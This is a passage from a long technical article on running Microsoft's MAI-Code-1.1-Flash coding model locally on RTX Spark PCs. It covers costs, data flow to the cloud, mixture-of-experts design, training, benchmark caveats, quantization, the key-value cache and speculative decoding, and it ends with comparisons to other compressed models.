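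A fairer comparison is with a small, cheap cloud model, and such models are getting cheaper. Microsoft AI priced the cloud version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash at a quarter of what it had charged for its predecessor. If a price of $5 per million tokens written fell to $1.25, recovering the cost of the Dev Box would take 5.8 billion tokens instead of 1.25 billion. In the simpler calculation that counts only writing, generating that many would take almost 18 working years, far longer than most people keep a computer.

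For someone who needs a powerful PC anyway, only the extra cost of one that can run the model matters. If a buyer already planned to spend $3,000 on a computer, the payback times in the table fall by half. Programmers who leave agents running overnight also recover the cost sooner. Saving on tokens is a weak reason for light users to buy the machine, but these users may value working offline or experimenting without worrying about the bill.

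According to an assessment quoted by Visual Studio Magazine (2026) in June, local models were "only a partial mitigation strategy" for Copilot costs. They suited simple coding help and summaries, but many of Copilot's more valuable features still depended on GitHub's metered cloud services.

### What leaves the PC

To continue a local task, a cloud model needs the user's request, the relevant parts of the conversation, and any necessary file contents or tool results from the PC. When Microsoft announced automatic routing, it did not say how much of this Copilot would send or whether Copilot would get the user's permission first. If an agent had read a confidential contract while using the local model, the contract's text would be part of the conversation that the cloud model continues.

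Models from two companies can also process the same code in a single request, because HydraFusion's Critique workflow uses a reviewer from a different model family.

GitHub has been more specific about what agents can access. On the day of the October event, GitHub (2026) made its local sandbox for Copilot generally available. The sandbox uses MXC to confine the commands an agent runs, and it can withhold saved passwords from them. But GitHub noted that "model execution and tool isolation are separate concerns". A cloud model can direct a tool inside a sandbox on the PC and receive whatever the tool finds, and a local model can use a tool that sends data over the internet. To keep a file out of the cloud, a user has to either block the agent's access to it or avoid both cloud models and tools that could upload it.

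송 pointed out that selecting a local model does not take GitHub Copilot offline. Copilot CLI has a separate offline setting. According to the developer site paulund, it stops the program from contacting GitHub's servers and turns off telemetry, the reports that software sends about its own use. With that setting on, a programmer who connects Copilot CLI to a model on the same machine can work without a network connection, but Copilot can no longer hand a task to GitHub's cloud models when the local model can't complete it.

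## The coding model MAI-Code-1.1-Flash

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is the model Microsoft wants programmers to run on the new PCs. It can work as an agent, exploring a software project, changing files and running commands. It accepts text and images, such as a screenshot of a broken web page, and produces text. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026), it has 138 billion parameters, uses 5 billion of them for each token, and has a context window of 256,000 tokens.

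Other sources give different figures for its size. Quickenden's account of the October demonstration gave 137 billion parameters, which matches the size listed for the June version in Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026). The extra billion may be the part that handles images, since the June model accepted only text. Some press reports gave 130 billion. DoNews' *微软计划将MAI Code 1.1 Flash模型集成至Windows 11* (2026) gave 13 billion, probably because of an error in converting 130 billion into Chinese units.

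### Why only 5 billion parameters work at a time

In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces some of the model's large blocks of weights with many smaller blocks, called experts. For each token, a small network scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and adds up their results:

*y* = Σ *gᵢ* *Eᵢ*(*x*), summed over the chosen experts

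Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *gᵢ* is the weight the scoring network gives that expert. The other experts do nothing for that token. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because training determines what each one handles, and this rarely matches a subject such as Python or databases.

This design matters on a PC because the machine has to fetch the active weights from memory for every token it writes. Fetching them usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The local version's weights occupy 53 GB, so the active share is about

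53 GB × 5 / 138 = 1.92 GB

If the PC's memory can deliver 300 GB per second, the model could write at most 156 tokens per second, while a dense model of the same size could write fewer than six. Real speeds are lower, partly because the PC must also read stored results from the conversation so far, but Vijayan still measured about 51 tokens per second with a long context.

On one of Microsoft's tests, the model used an average of 17,000 tokens per task. Generating that many takes less than six minutes at 51 tokens per second, but about 50 minutes at the dense model's maximum speed.

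A mixture of experts saves time but not memory. The next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them available, and Microsoft recommends more than 120 GB of memory. Some programmers have worked around this with other models. *Run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on Gaming PC* (Ganglani, 2026) describes Strata, a free installer that uses the same kind of design to run a 125-billion-parameter model on a gaming PC whose graphics card has only 12 GB of memory.

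### What "unveiled in October" means

| Date in 2026 | Release | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | MAI-Code-1-Flash, text only | Cloud, at first for some individual GitHub Copilot users in VS Code |
| August 11 | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, with image input and a lower price | Cloud, across GitHub Copilot |
| October 7 | Compressed version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Download for PCs |
| November 17 | MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash | Cloud |

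MAI-Code-1.1-Flash had been in public use for eight weeks when Microsoft presented it in San Francisco in October. The company offered a smaller copy of the model and announced that GitHub Copilot's router would be able to use it. Microsoft AI published the news as an update at the top of its August announcement.

Microsoft had already told developers at Build in June that its models were coming to the N1X, the Nvidia chip in RTX Spark laptops. CentrumXP (2026) reported that Microsoft would retire the June version of the coding model on September 10, so it was probably gone by October.

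Microsoft AI says the model was available to download on October 7, about four weeks before El Bruno ran it in the Copilot app.

### How Microsoft trained it

Microsoft did not start from nothing. It took a compressed, partly trained version of MAI-Thinking-1, its reasoning model, and turned it into a coding model in three steps:

1. Engineers trained it on selected examples of following instructions and completing tasks, so that it would answer reliably in the right format.
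2. It then practiced on about 2 million artificial agent tasks, beginning with simpler ones.
3. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. This stage used more than 150,000 environments, which are simulated workplaces with their own code and tools.

Microsoft did much of this training inside GitHub Copilot's harness, the software that supplies the model with files, instructions and tools, so the model learned to use the same tools it would have in daily work. The two model cards describe the training in nearly the same words and with the same numbers, so they do not explain why version 1.1 is better than its predecessor. Microsoft AI wrote only that developers had asked for better performance in the terminal and with .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, and that it had focused on both.

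The training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text and fewer than a million images, according to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026). The sources included public GitHub repositories, Wikipedia, the Common Crawl archive of web pages, licensed collections and pages gathered by the Bing crawler.

Microsoft also used prompts from people on GitHub Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who had not opted out. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers to these prompts. Microsoft did not train it to copy Copilot's original answers. Xu (2026) wrote in *MAI-Code-1-Flash* that the company does not train on data from Copilot Business and Enterprise customers.

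### The claim of no distillation

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. It is a cheap way to improve a model, but many AI companies forbid customers from distilling their models into competing ones. A business may therefore prefer a coding model without that legal uncertainty.

In June, Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) described a model trained "without distillation from third-party models". The data summary for version 1.1 makes a narrower claim, that Microsoft did not use publicly available general-purpose models to create synthetic data "for direct training". Microsoft did train the model on the output of its own internal models, including early versions of MAI-Thinking-1, so the claim excludes only distillation from other companies' models.

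The words "direct training" also do not rule out indirect influence. By December 2025, when Microsoft stopped crawling the web for this model, public websites and GitHub repositories contained a great deal of text and code written by ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems. Some of it almost certainly entered the training data. That is different from deliberately copying a competitor, and any company that trains on the recent web faces the same problem. Outsiders cannot check the claim because Microsoft has published only descriptions of its data.

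### License and download terms

A model's license determines what people may do with its weights, so being able to download them does not by itself make the model open source. In the August model card, Microsoft listed its ordinary customer agreements for GitHub and Microsoft products and described the model as intended for commercial use within GitHub Copilot. Microsoft did not offer a download at the time.

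Microsoft AI's October update announced the download but did not name a license. AnotherWrapper's *Hy3 vs MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* lists the model as proprietary, although that may reflect only the August terms. El Bruno points to an official Microsoft repository called MAI-Code for releases and feedback. A company that wants to retrain the model, pass it on or use it outside Copilot should first check whether the terms that come with the files allow it.

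### Results on Microsoft's tests

Microsoft's main results come from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and the model must change the code so that the project's tests pass. Terminal-Bench 2.1, which GitHub also used to test HydraFusion, contains tasks done in a terminal, such as installing and configuring software.

Microsoft ran every model in the same Copilot harness in VS Code with the same settings. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved and the average number of tokens it used per completed task.

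| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Tokens per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 72.6% | 8,600 | 62.9% | 17,000 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 71.6% | 10,800 | 51.7% | 14,200 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.8% | 20,900 | 49.4% | 25,500 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 9,400 | 60.7% | 21,900 |

The model improved on the June version almost entirely on Terminal-Bench, where its score rose 11.2 points. Microsoft describes this in its announcement as a "22% improvement", which is relative to the earlier score. A one-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is five problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

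Microsoft AI also claimed that the new version uses 25% fewer tokens to complete a task in GitHub Copilot. In the table, token use fell by 20% on SWE-bench Verified and rose by 20% on Terminal-Bench. The claim can be consistent with these results if everyday Copilot work is more like SWE-bench Verified than Terminal-Bench, but the reduction depends on the task. On hard terminal work, the model seems to succeed more often partly because it uses more tokens.

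The two model cards show how much such results depend on the setup. In June, Microsoft reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 66.6% of SWE-bench Verified with 27,300 tokens per task. In August, it reported 69.8% with 20,900 tokens for the same model. With the August figures, the June model's lead over Haiku shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1.8, and its token savings fall from "up to 60%" to 48%.

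The choice of competitors also makes the model look better. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were the small, cheap models of earlier generations. Microsoft left out GPT-5.6 Luna, even though Xu had compared the June model with it two weeks before. Microsoft also trained its own model in the Copilot harness used for the test, while Anthropic and OpenAI trained theirs mainly for other environments. The test is therefore fair for someone choosing a model within Copilot, but less useful for someone choosing between Copilot and another coding tool.

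On Microsoft's own test of the new image feature, which involves building web apps from screenshots, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash scored 42.1%, GPT-5.4 mini 39.3%, and Haiku 10.0%. On the hardest level of a separate benchmark, Vision2Web, Haiku came first with 13.7%, and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash scored 11.5%. The reversal suggests that Microsoft's test suits its own model, or that something in the setup lowered Haiku's score.

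There is less evidence about how well the local version performs. Microsoft AI described its scores on the two main benchmarks as "comparable" to those of the full version but gave no figures in that announcement. 송 reported that the local version scored higher than the cloud version on a terminal test. Compression removes information, so it should not make a model more capable. The higher score probably means that the two versions perform so similarly that either could score higher by chance.

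### Results from daily use

Xu used data from VS Code users between June 2 and July 24 to examine whether programmers kept the code the June version wrote, which benchmarks cannot show. One measure was the code survival rate, the share of AI-written code still present after ten minutes of active editing. Another was how many exchanges a programmer needed before making a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project.

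The June model did better than Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini on the quality measures. Compared with the June model, GPT-5.6 Luna had a 3% higher code survival rate and users accepted its suggestions 4% more often, but it used 67% more tokens per exchange and 17% more exchanges per commit. Multiplying the last two medians gives a rough estimate of nearly twice as many tokens per commit, which is a steep price for a small gain in quality if the user pays by the token.

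These users chose their own models, so people with harder problems may have picked Luna. To avoid this bias, Microsoft also ran an experiment in which Copilot's Auto feature assigned the model. Users who got MAI-Code-1-Flash were 6% more likely to return within two days than those who got GPT-5.4 mini, and 11% more likely than those who got Haiku 4.5. The experiment is better evidence than the first comparison, but it did not include Luna, the stronger competitor.

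For version 1.1, Microsoft AI reported that code survival rose by another 4% and return visits by 9%. All these figures are for the cloud versions.

Outsiders do not seem to have published a benchmark of the local version in its first two months. El Bruno's 95-second wait for an answer to a greeting does not show how fast the model would run on an RTX Spark PC. The most useful new test would run the downloaded model, in Copilot, on recent problems that Microsoft had not used in training. Microsoft removed known benchmark problems from its training data, but it also trained the model on many tasks like those in SWE-bench, which may raise the model's SWE-bench score more than its general ability.

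### What the cloud version costs

DataNorth's *Microsoft Launches MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash* gives the June model's price as $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written. AnotherWrapper lists version 1.1 at $0.20 and $1.20. Both prices are 73% lower, which matches the reduction GitHub (2026) announced on August 11. Microsoft rounded the new price to "a quarter of the cost".

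At these rates, a task in which an agent reads 200,000 new tokens and writes 17,000 costs about six cents. A programmer would need to run thousands of such tasks on a PC to save a few hundred dollars.

### Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller local alternative

On November 5, a month after the event, Microsoft promoted another local coding model. *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) explains how to connect GitHub Copilot to Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Foundry Local is Microsoft's software for running models on a user's own computer.

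Qwen scores higher and needs much less memory. Meswani cites a score of 73.0% for Qwen on Terminal-Bench 2.1, about ten points more than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder and more varied set of programming problems, Qwen scored 61.7% and Microsoft's June model scored 51.2%. Microsoft gave no result on that test for version 1.1. Qwen takes up about 18 GB when its weights are stored in 4 bits each. It fits on a 24 GB graphics card with a context window of 64,000 tokens, and a card with 32 GB or more allows up to about 262,000.

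The scores are not directly comparable, because Qwen's come from its own published results and Microsoft measured its model in the Copilot harness. Neither set covers the compressed version that a programmer would run. Qwen may also use more tokens per task, and every token takes time on a PC. Still, ten points is a large gap, and Microsoft has published no results that close it.

Microsoft's model seems to be faster than Qwen. A Microsoft employee tested Qwen on a pre-release laptop that Lenovo had provided, with an RTX Spark chip and 64 GB of memory. According to Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026), Qwen wrote 44.7 tokens per second on a short coding test and about 27 during three hours of reviewing two open-source projects. Vijayan's figure for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash was 51 tokens per second with a long context. The two tests used different machines and software, but MAI-Code-1.1-Flash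 has only 5 billion active parameters, which should make it faster.

Qwen is the more practical choice for a programmer with a 24 GB graphics card or a 64 GB laptop, because Microsoft's model is too large to run comfortably on either. A 128 GB machine can run both models, so it makes sense for a programmer who has one to try both on their own code. Microsoft's model has the advantages of being faster and having been trained inside Copilot, while Qwen has better published scores.

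### MAI Code 2 and the leading cloud models

Six weeks after the October event, Microsoft released a new generation of coding models. GitHub (2026) added MAI Code 2 and the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash to Copilot on November 17. GitHub recommends the larger model for deep debugging, changes across many files and reasoning about a whole project, and the Flash model for explanations, small edits and routine fixes.

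Both models appear to run only in the cloud. TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026) lists GitHub Copilot as the only place to get the larger model, with several other online services to follow. TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026) adds a limited preview in Microsoft Foundry, a cloud platform for AI developers. By early December, Microsoft had announced no download of either, so its model for PCs was a generation behind its online models.

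Microsoft markets the new models on price. Microsoft's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* claims that MAI Code 2 achieves 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5, averaged over four coding benchmarks, at 5% of the cost. 吴 (2026), in *微软编程 AI 模型*, gives the average costs per task behind the claim as $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5.

TrustList notes that Microsoft calculated its models' costs with a 50% promotional discount. At full price, MAI Code 2 would cost about $0.62 per task, or 10% as much as Opus 5.5 and 81% as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. The Flash model would cost 130% as much as GPT-6 Luna, a similar OpenAI model, rather than the 65% Microsoft reported. No one outside Microsoft had tested either of its models when TrustList compiled its entries.

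*At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) describes the strategy as a bet that software teams need affordable models for particular jobs more than the best model for every job. The same reasoning applies to the local model, except that the user accepts an even less capable model in exchange for control over the code.

Microsoft has not published a direct comparison between MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and the leading cloud models, which in November included Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. The leading models would almost certainly do better, since GitHub calls the local model's cloud version "small-tier" and recommends it for lightweight work. But Fable 5.2 requires data retention by default, and business customers can use it only if an administrator turns it on (GitHub, 2026). A company that cannot accept those terms may find a weaker model on its own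 machines more useful.

### Which tasks suit the local model

Xu recommended the June version for exploring code, making small changes, writing or improving tests, and fixing bugs. Version 1.1 is better in the terminal, but even the cloud version failed 37% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. The local model therefore suits jobs where a failure is easy to notice and undo. If a bug makes an existing test fail, the agent can rerun that test to check its repair. A programmer can also let it draft documentation or search for unused code, as in Vijayan's demonstration, and then review the result.

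MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is a poor choice for a rare crash that involves several services, a redesign that touches dozens of files, or a security-critical change with no good tests. There, a plausible wrong answer can waste more of a programmer's time than the model saves, and a stronger cloud model is usually worth its price. If the code must stay on the premises, the local model can still help with parts of the work, such as explaining an unfamiliar file or writing a test that reproduces the crash, while the programmer does the diagnosis.

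## How a 276 GB model was made to fit in a PC

At full precision, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash takes up 276 GB, more than twice the memory of the largest RTX Spark PC. Microsoft reduced the weights to 53 GB by quantizing them, which means storing each one with fewer bits. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, and the PC's memory still has to hold other data besides the weights.

### Rounding the weights

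A weight is a single number, such as 0.0473. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, while 3 bits can represent only eight. There are 8 bits in a byte, so at 16 bits per weight the model needs

138 billion × 16 / 8 = 276 billion bytes

To manage with so few values, quantization software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group a scale, *s*. It stores each weight *w* as a small whole number *q*, and the PC multiplies *q* by the scale to get an approximate weight, *ŵ*:

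*q* = round(*w* / *s*)

*ŵ* = *s* × *q*

Suppose a group contains the weights 0.30, −0.11, 0.04 and −0.22. With 3 bits, the software can use the whole numbers from −3 to 3 and leave the eighth code unused. A scale of 0.10 lets this range just reach the largest weight. The software stores 3, −1, 0 and −2, which the PC multiplies by the scale to get 0.30, −0.10, 0 and −0.20. The smallest weight has been rounded to 0, but the other three are close to their original values.

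One unusually large weight can make the others in its group much less accurate. If the first weight were 3.00, the scale would have to be 1.00, and the other three would round to zero. In smaller groups, a large weight affects fewer others, but every group needs its own scale, which takes up memory. *GLM-5.3-Flash-W4A16*, a 4-bit version of a Chinese model, uses one scale for every 128 weights. If each scale takes 16 bits, that adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

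Microsoft's version averages 53 × 8 / 138 = 3.07 bits per weight, which is unusually close to its "3-bit" label. RigBase's *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next*, for example, uses an average of 4.89 bits for a popular "4-bit" format. The extra 0.07 bits add up to about 1.25 GB across the model. All the scales have to fit in that space, along with the additional bits for any weights stored with more than 3. Microsoft therefore either stored few weights with more than 3 bits or stored some with fewer.

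### Choosing what to round most

Vijayan describes the 53 GB version as a "mixed-precision checkpoint", meaning some weights have more bits than others. Using fewer bits for the experts would save the most memory, because they contain most of the weights. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the model from which Microsoft derived the coding model, describes layers that use 8 of their 512 experts for each token. A rounding error in one expert therefore affects fewer tokens than an error in a layer that every token uses.

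*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next FP6-INT8*, a compressed version of an Alibaba model, follows this pattern. It uses 6 bits for the experts, 8 for most of the layers that every token passes through, and 16 for most of the rest. Microsoft had much less room for higher-precision weights. If it kept 3% of the weights at 8 bits, the other 97% would have to average 2.92 bits, including their scales, to keep the total at 53 GB.

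Engineers can also reduce the loss by choosing the scales carefully. Rounding each weight to the nearest available value is not always best, because a weight's effect depends on the numbers it multiplies. In calibration, engineers run sample text through the original model and record the inputs that reach each layer. They then look for scales and roundings that change the layer's output as little as possible:

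minimize ‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖²

*W* stands for the layer's original weights, *Ŵ* for the rounded ones and *X* for the recorded inputs.

If the typical inputs to the four weights above are 1, 2, 1 and 5, the original output is −0.98. With a scale of 0.10, the output is −0.90. With a scale of 0.11, the weights become 0.33, −0.11, 0 and −0.22, and the output is −0.99. The first weight is now less accurate, but the output is much closer to the original because the weight with the largest input is exact.

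The sample text should resemble the model's future work. Calibrating on English prose, for instance, might sacrifice weights that matter for programming. A method can also work well on one kind of text and badly on another. Unsloth, a company that specializes in compressed models, therefore reports results in seven categories, including coding, tool use and math, in *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash*, its guide to one such model.

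### Why 53 GB of weights calls for a 128 GB computer

Microsoft AI recommends more than 120 GB of memory, over twice the size of the weights. Part of the difference goes to the key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results from the conversation so far.

At each layer, the model calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine which parts of the text are relevant, then draws on the corresponding values. The cache saves these keys and values, so it grows with the conversation. Its size in bytes is

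2 × *L* × *H* × *D* × *T* × *b*

The 2 is for keys and values. *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of key-value heads (sets of keys and values) in each layer, *D* the length of each key or value, *T* the number of tokens, and *b* the number of bytes per stored number.

MAI-Thinking-1 has 8 such heads, with keys and values of length 128. Only one layer in six covers the whole conversation, and the others look back at most 512 tokens. The coding model probably has a similar design, although its number of layers is unknown. In Microsoft AI's list of model sizes, the two closest to the coding model have 36 and 42 layers. With 42 layers, seven would cover the whole conversation. At 2 bytes per number, a full window of about 262,000 tokens would need

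2 × 7 × 8 × 128 × 262,144 × 2 = 7.5 billion bytes

The other 35 layers would add less than 0.1 GB. If all 42 covered the whole conversation, the cache would take up 45 GB, almost as much as the compressed weights.

Microsoft puts peak memory use at 75.5 GB, which is 22.5 GB more than the weights take up. The estimated cache accounts for only a third of the difference. The rest could include working memory for the software that runs the model, a second model that speeds up text generation, or a larger cache than estimated. For example, if the coding model kept all 78 layers of MAI-Thinking-1, its cache would take 14 GB.

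Windows and ordinary programs share the same memory. On the 64 GB Lenovo laptop that a Microsoft employee used to test Qwen3.8-27B, about half was set aside for the GPU, leaving 30.8 GiB for Windows (a GiB is 7% larger than a GB). The user can change this split in Nvidia's app, then restart the computer, but 75.5 GB would not fit in a 64 GB machine at any setting. A 128 GB machine has more than 50 GB left for Windows, a browser, the code editor and whatever the agent builds and tests.

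The recipe in *(MiaAI_lab) New Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 recipe for 1× DGX Spark*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, similarly reserves 26 GiB of memory for the rest of the system by default. The DGX Spark is Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI developers. Notebookcheck describes RTX Spark as "practically identical on paper", so tests on one are a reasonable guide to the other.

A PC can run a larger model if its user leaves less memory for other programs. According to *Step-3.5-Flash on Single Spark with 256k context*, a 196-billion-parameter model ran on the same kind of desktop with its full context window. The model used about 125.5 of the 128 GB, even with the cache quantized to 8 bits. That is practical on a machine that does nothing else, but not on a programmer's main PC.

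Model designers are shrinking the cache too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that stores its main cache as 4-bit numbers and reuses cached results across layers.

### What limits the speed

The GPU has to fetch the active weights for every token, so its speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. In tests by LMSYS (2025), a 20-billion-parameter model generated 49.7 tokens per second on a DGX Spark and 205 on a GeForce RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card. LMSYS attributed the difference mainly to the Spark's slower memory.

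CPU-Monkey's *NVIDIA N1X* lists the bandwidth of the main RTX Spark chip as 301 GB per second. The GPU has to read the coding model's 1.92 GB of active weights for every token it writes, so that bandwidth would allow at most 157 tokens per second. Vijayan's median of 51.12 tokens per second was for an input of 120,000 tokens. The GPU also has to read the cache for every token, and the cache grows with the input. With the 42-layer design above, the cache for 120,000 tokens is 3.44 GB, which is larger than the active weights.

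| Assumption | Data read per token | Maximum speed, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights, very short conversation | 1.92 GB | 157 |
| Compressed weights, 120,000 tokens in an 8-bit cache | 3.64 GB | 83 |
| Compressed weights, 120,000 tokens in a 16-bit cache | 5.36 GB | 56 |
| Original 16-bit weights (if they fit), 120,000 tokens in a 16-bit cache | 13.44 GB | 22 |

These ceilings depend on an assumed number of layers and on memory always delivering its rated speed, but they still explain why small weights help less as a session gets longer. By 120,000 tokens, compressing the cache would help more than compressing the weights further.

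A programmer's test of Qwen3.8-27B shows the same slowdown on other hardware. In *How I Run Local LLMs for Coding (and Why the Quant Matters)*, the model generated about 95 tokens per second after a prompt of 6,700 tokens, but 52 after one of 107,000. A speed measured on a short prompt therefore overstates how fast the model will run for an agent that has built up a long context over an hour of work.

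### Writing several tokens per pass

So far, the estimates assume that the GPU reads the weights once for every token. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens from one reading. vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models, describes the method:

1. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens.
2. The main model checks all of them in a single pass.
3. The software accepts the proposals up to the first one that fails the check. The main model supplies the next token itself.

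Much code is predictable, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, so a small model can often guess what comes next. Unlike quantization, speculative decoding increases speed without reducing quality, because the main model checks every token the small model proposes.

If the draft model proposes *k* tokens and each has the same chance *a* of passing, the average number of tokens per pass is

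(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

With three proposals and an 80% chance of success for each, the average is 2.95.

The Lenovo test shows how much speculative decoding can help. Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, so each pass reads all 19.1 GB of its weights. The laptop's memory bandwidth of 301 GB per second allows at most 16 passes per second, which would limit it to 16 tokens per second without speculative decoding. In the Microsoft employee's test, it generated about 27 tokens per second during long agent work. Each pass produced an average of 3.58 tokens in the first half hour.

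Speculative decoding speeds up a mixture of experts less than a dense model, because four tokens may need four different sets of experts. According to NVIDIA, speculative decoding and one other technique doubled the speed of two dense Qwen models in llama.cpp, a popular program for running local models, but made similar mixture-of-experts models only 1.6 times as fast.

In the worst case, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash needs four completely separate sets of active weights, or 7.7 GB, to check three proposed tokens and calculate the next one. The GPU can read the 3.4 GB cache once for the whole pass, so it would read 11.1 GB to produce an average of 2.95 tokens. This raises the ceiling with a long context from 56 to 80 tokens per second. The true ceiling would be higher, because all the tokens share the layers outside the experts.

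Vijayan's post presents both quantization and speculative decoding as ways to run the model on RTX Spark, so both probably contributed to the 51 tokens per second. That is well below the ceiling of 80. Memory rarely delivers its full rated bandwidth, and drafting takes time. The layers that every token uses may also use more bits per weight than average. If the 5 billion active parameters averaged 6 bits each, for example, the GPU would read 3.75 GB of weights per token instead of 1.92.

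Results this good depend on careful tuning. *Pushing Qwen3.5-122B from 28.3 to 51 tok per second* (2026) describes how a developer made a similar-sized model run 80% faster on a DGX Spark. The developer combined 4-bit and 8-bit weights with speculative decoding, and cache compression was optional. But speculative decoding can slow a model down when it doesn't suit the software or hardware. The instructions for *GLM-5.3-Flash-W4A16* tell users to turn it off, a change that made that version 57.6% faster for a single user.

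### How much quality the model loses

Microsoft has the best evidence on how compression affected the model's performance, since it can run both versions. But Microsoft AI described the compressed model's results only as "comparable" to the original's 72.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

The two results could be "comparable" even if compression made the model slightly worse. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so a score on it has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points from chance alone. If the compressed model scored 70%, Microsoft could reasonably call the two results comparable, but a programmer who used the model all day might notice the difference.

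The tests are also a poor guide to very long sessions, since even on Terminal-Bench the original used an average of only 17,000 tokens per completed task. A small error early in a session can lead an agent to open the wrong file or misread a test result, and later steps build on that mistake. The compressed model has a full-size context window, so it can accept as much text as the original, but it may not use the text as well.

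Unsloth has published a more detailed comparison for another mixture of experts, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which has 428 billion parameters. It measured how often the compressed model's most likely next token matched the original's. On coding, the "2-bit" version matched 91.2% of the time and the "4-bit" version 97.6%. Judging by their file sizes, these versions average about 2.7 and 4.7 bits per weight.

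Microsoft's average falls between two of Unsloth's "3-bit" versions, which use 3.0 and 3.3 bits. Those versions matched the original on 89.9% and 91.2% of tokens in general chat, and on 96.3% and 96.8% in math. The 4-bit version matched it on 97.3% in chat and 99.0% in math, so for that model, using a fourth bit removed most of the mismatches caused by compression.

The comparison is limited because MiniMax's developers already used 4-bit numbers for the experts in the original model, so a 4-bit version would be expected to stay close to it, while Microsoft started from 16 bits. A different token is also often harmless, since an agent can call a variable "count" or "total" and still write a correct program. But over a task of 17,000 tokens, a model that differs on 9% of them would differ about 1,500 times, and some of those differences will matter.

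### Nemotron, DeepSeek V4 Flash and other models near 2 bits

Microsoft promised two other compressed models for the new PCs. One is a version of Nvidia's Nemotron with more than 70 billion parameters. Millward reported that Microsoft would store it at 2 bits per weight, in just over 20 GB of memory. At exactly 2 bits each, 70 billion weights would take 17.5 GB, so scales and higher-precision layers probably account for most of the rest. At that size, Nemotron could run on a 64 GB laptop, which doesn't have enough memory for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. But two bits allow only four values per weight, so good calibration matters even more.

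The other model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters. At Microsoft's average of 3.07 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 109 GB, leaving little of a 128 GB machine's memory for the cache and Windows. The average would have to be closer to 2 bits, at which the weights would take up 71 GB.

Outsiders have already run the model at about 2.6 bits. Ivanov (2026), in *Does the code compile?*, tested a 91 GB version on an Asus desktop with 128 GB of memory and nearly the same hardware as an RTX Spark PC. Ivanov gave several models six programming tasks in different languages, ran each task five times, and checked the code with hidden tests. Classmethod's *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash* reports a smaller trial of a larger model on a DGX Spark.

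| Model | Size of weights | Approximate bits per weight | Tokens per second | Coding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18 GB | 5.3 | 31 | 28 of 30 attempts passed (Ivanov) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | 4.3 | 39 | 26 of 30 attempts passed (Ivanov) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 GB | 2.6 | 20 | 25 of 30 attempts passed (Ivanov) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 109 GB | 2.7 | 17.7 | 5 of 5 repairs and 5 of 5 new programs passed (Classmethod) |

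These results show that models can still write working code at less than 3 bits. Neither test included the full-precision versions, so the results do not show how much performance the models lost to compression. The tasks were also short. DeepSeek's median time in Ivanov's test was 118 seconds, but its slowest attempt took 27 minutes.

Ivanov's repeated runs also show that small tests can mislead. On the first run, gpt-oss-120b solved all six tasks and looked like the winner, but it solved a task about concurrency, in which parts of a program run at the same time, in only one of five runs.

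The comparison between DeepSeek and Qwen is the most useful for choosing a model. DeepSeek has ten times as many parameters as Qwen, yet it passed three fewer attempts and typically took twice as long. A difference of three attempts out of 30 could be chance, but Ivanov's test gives no reason to prefer a very large model at 2.6 bits to a small one at 5. Microsoft's versions of Nemotron and DeepSeek will be worth the memory they use only if they do better on real programming work than models like Qwen3.8-27B, which a 64 GB laptop can already run.

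## Surface Laptop Ultra and the other RTX Spark computers

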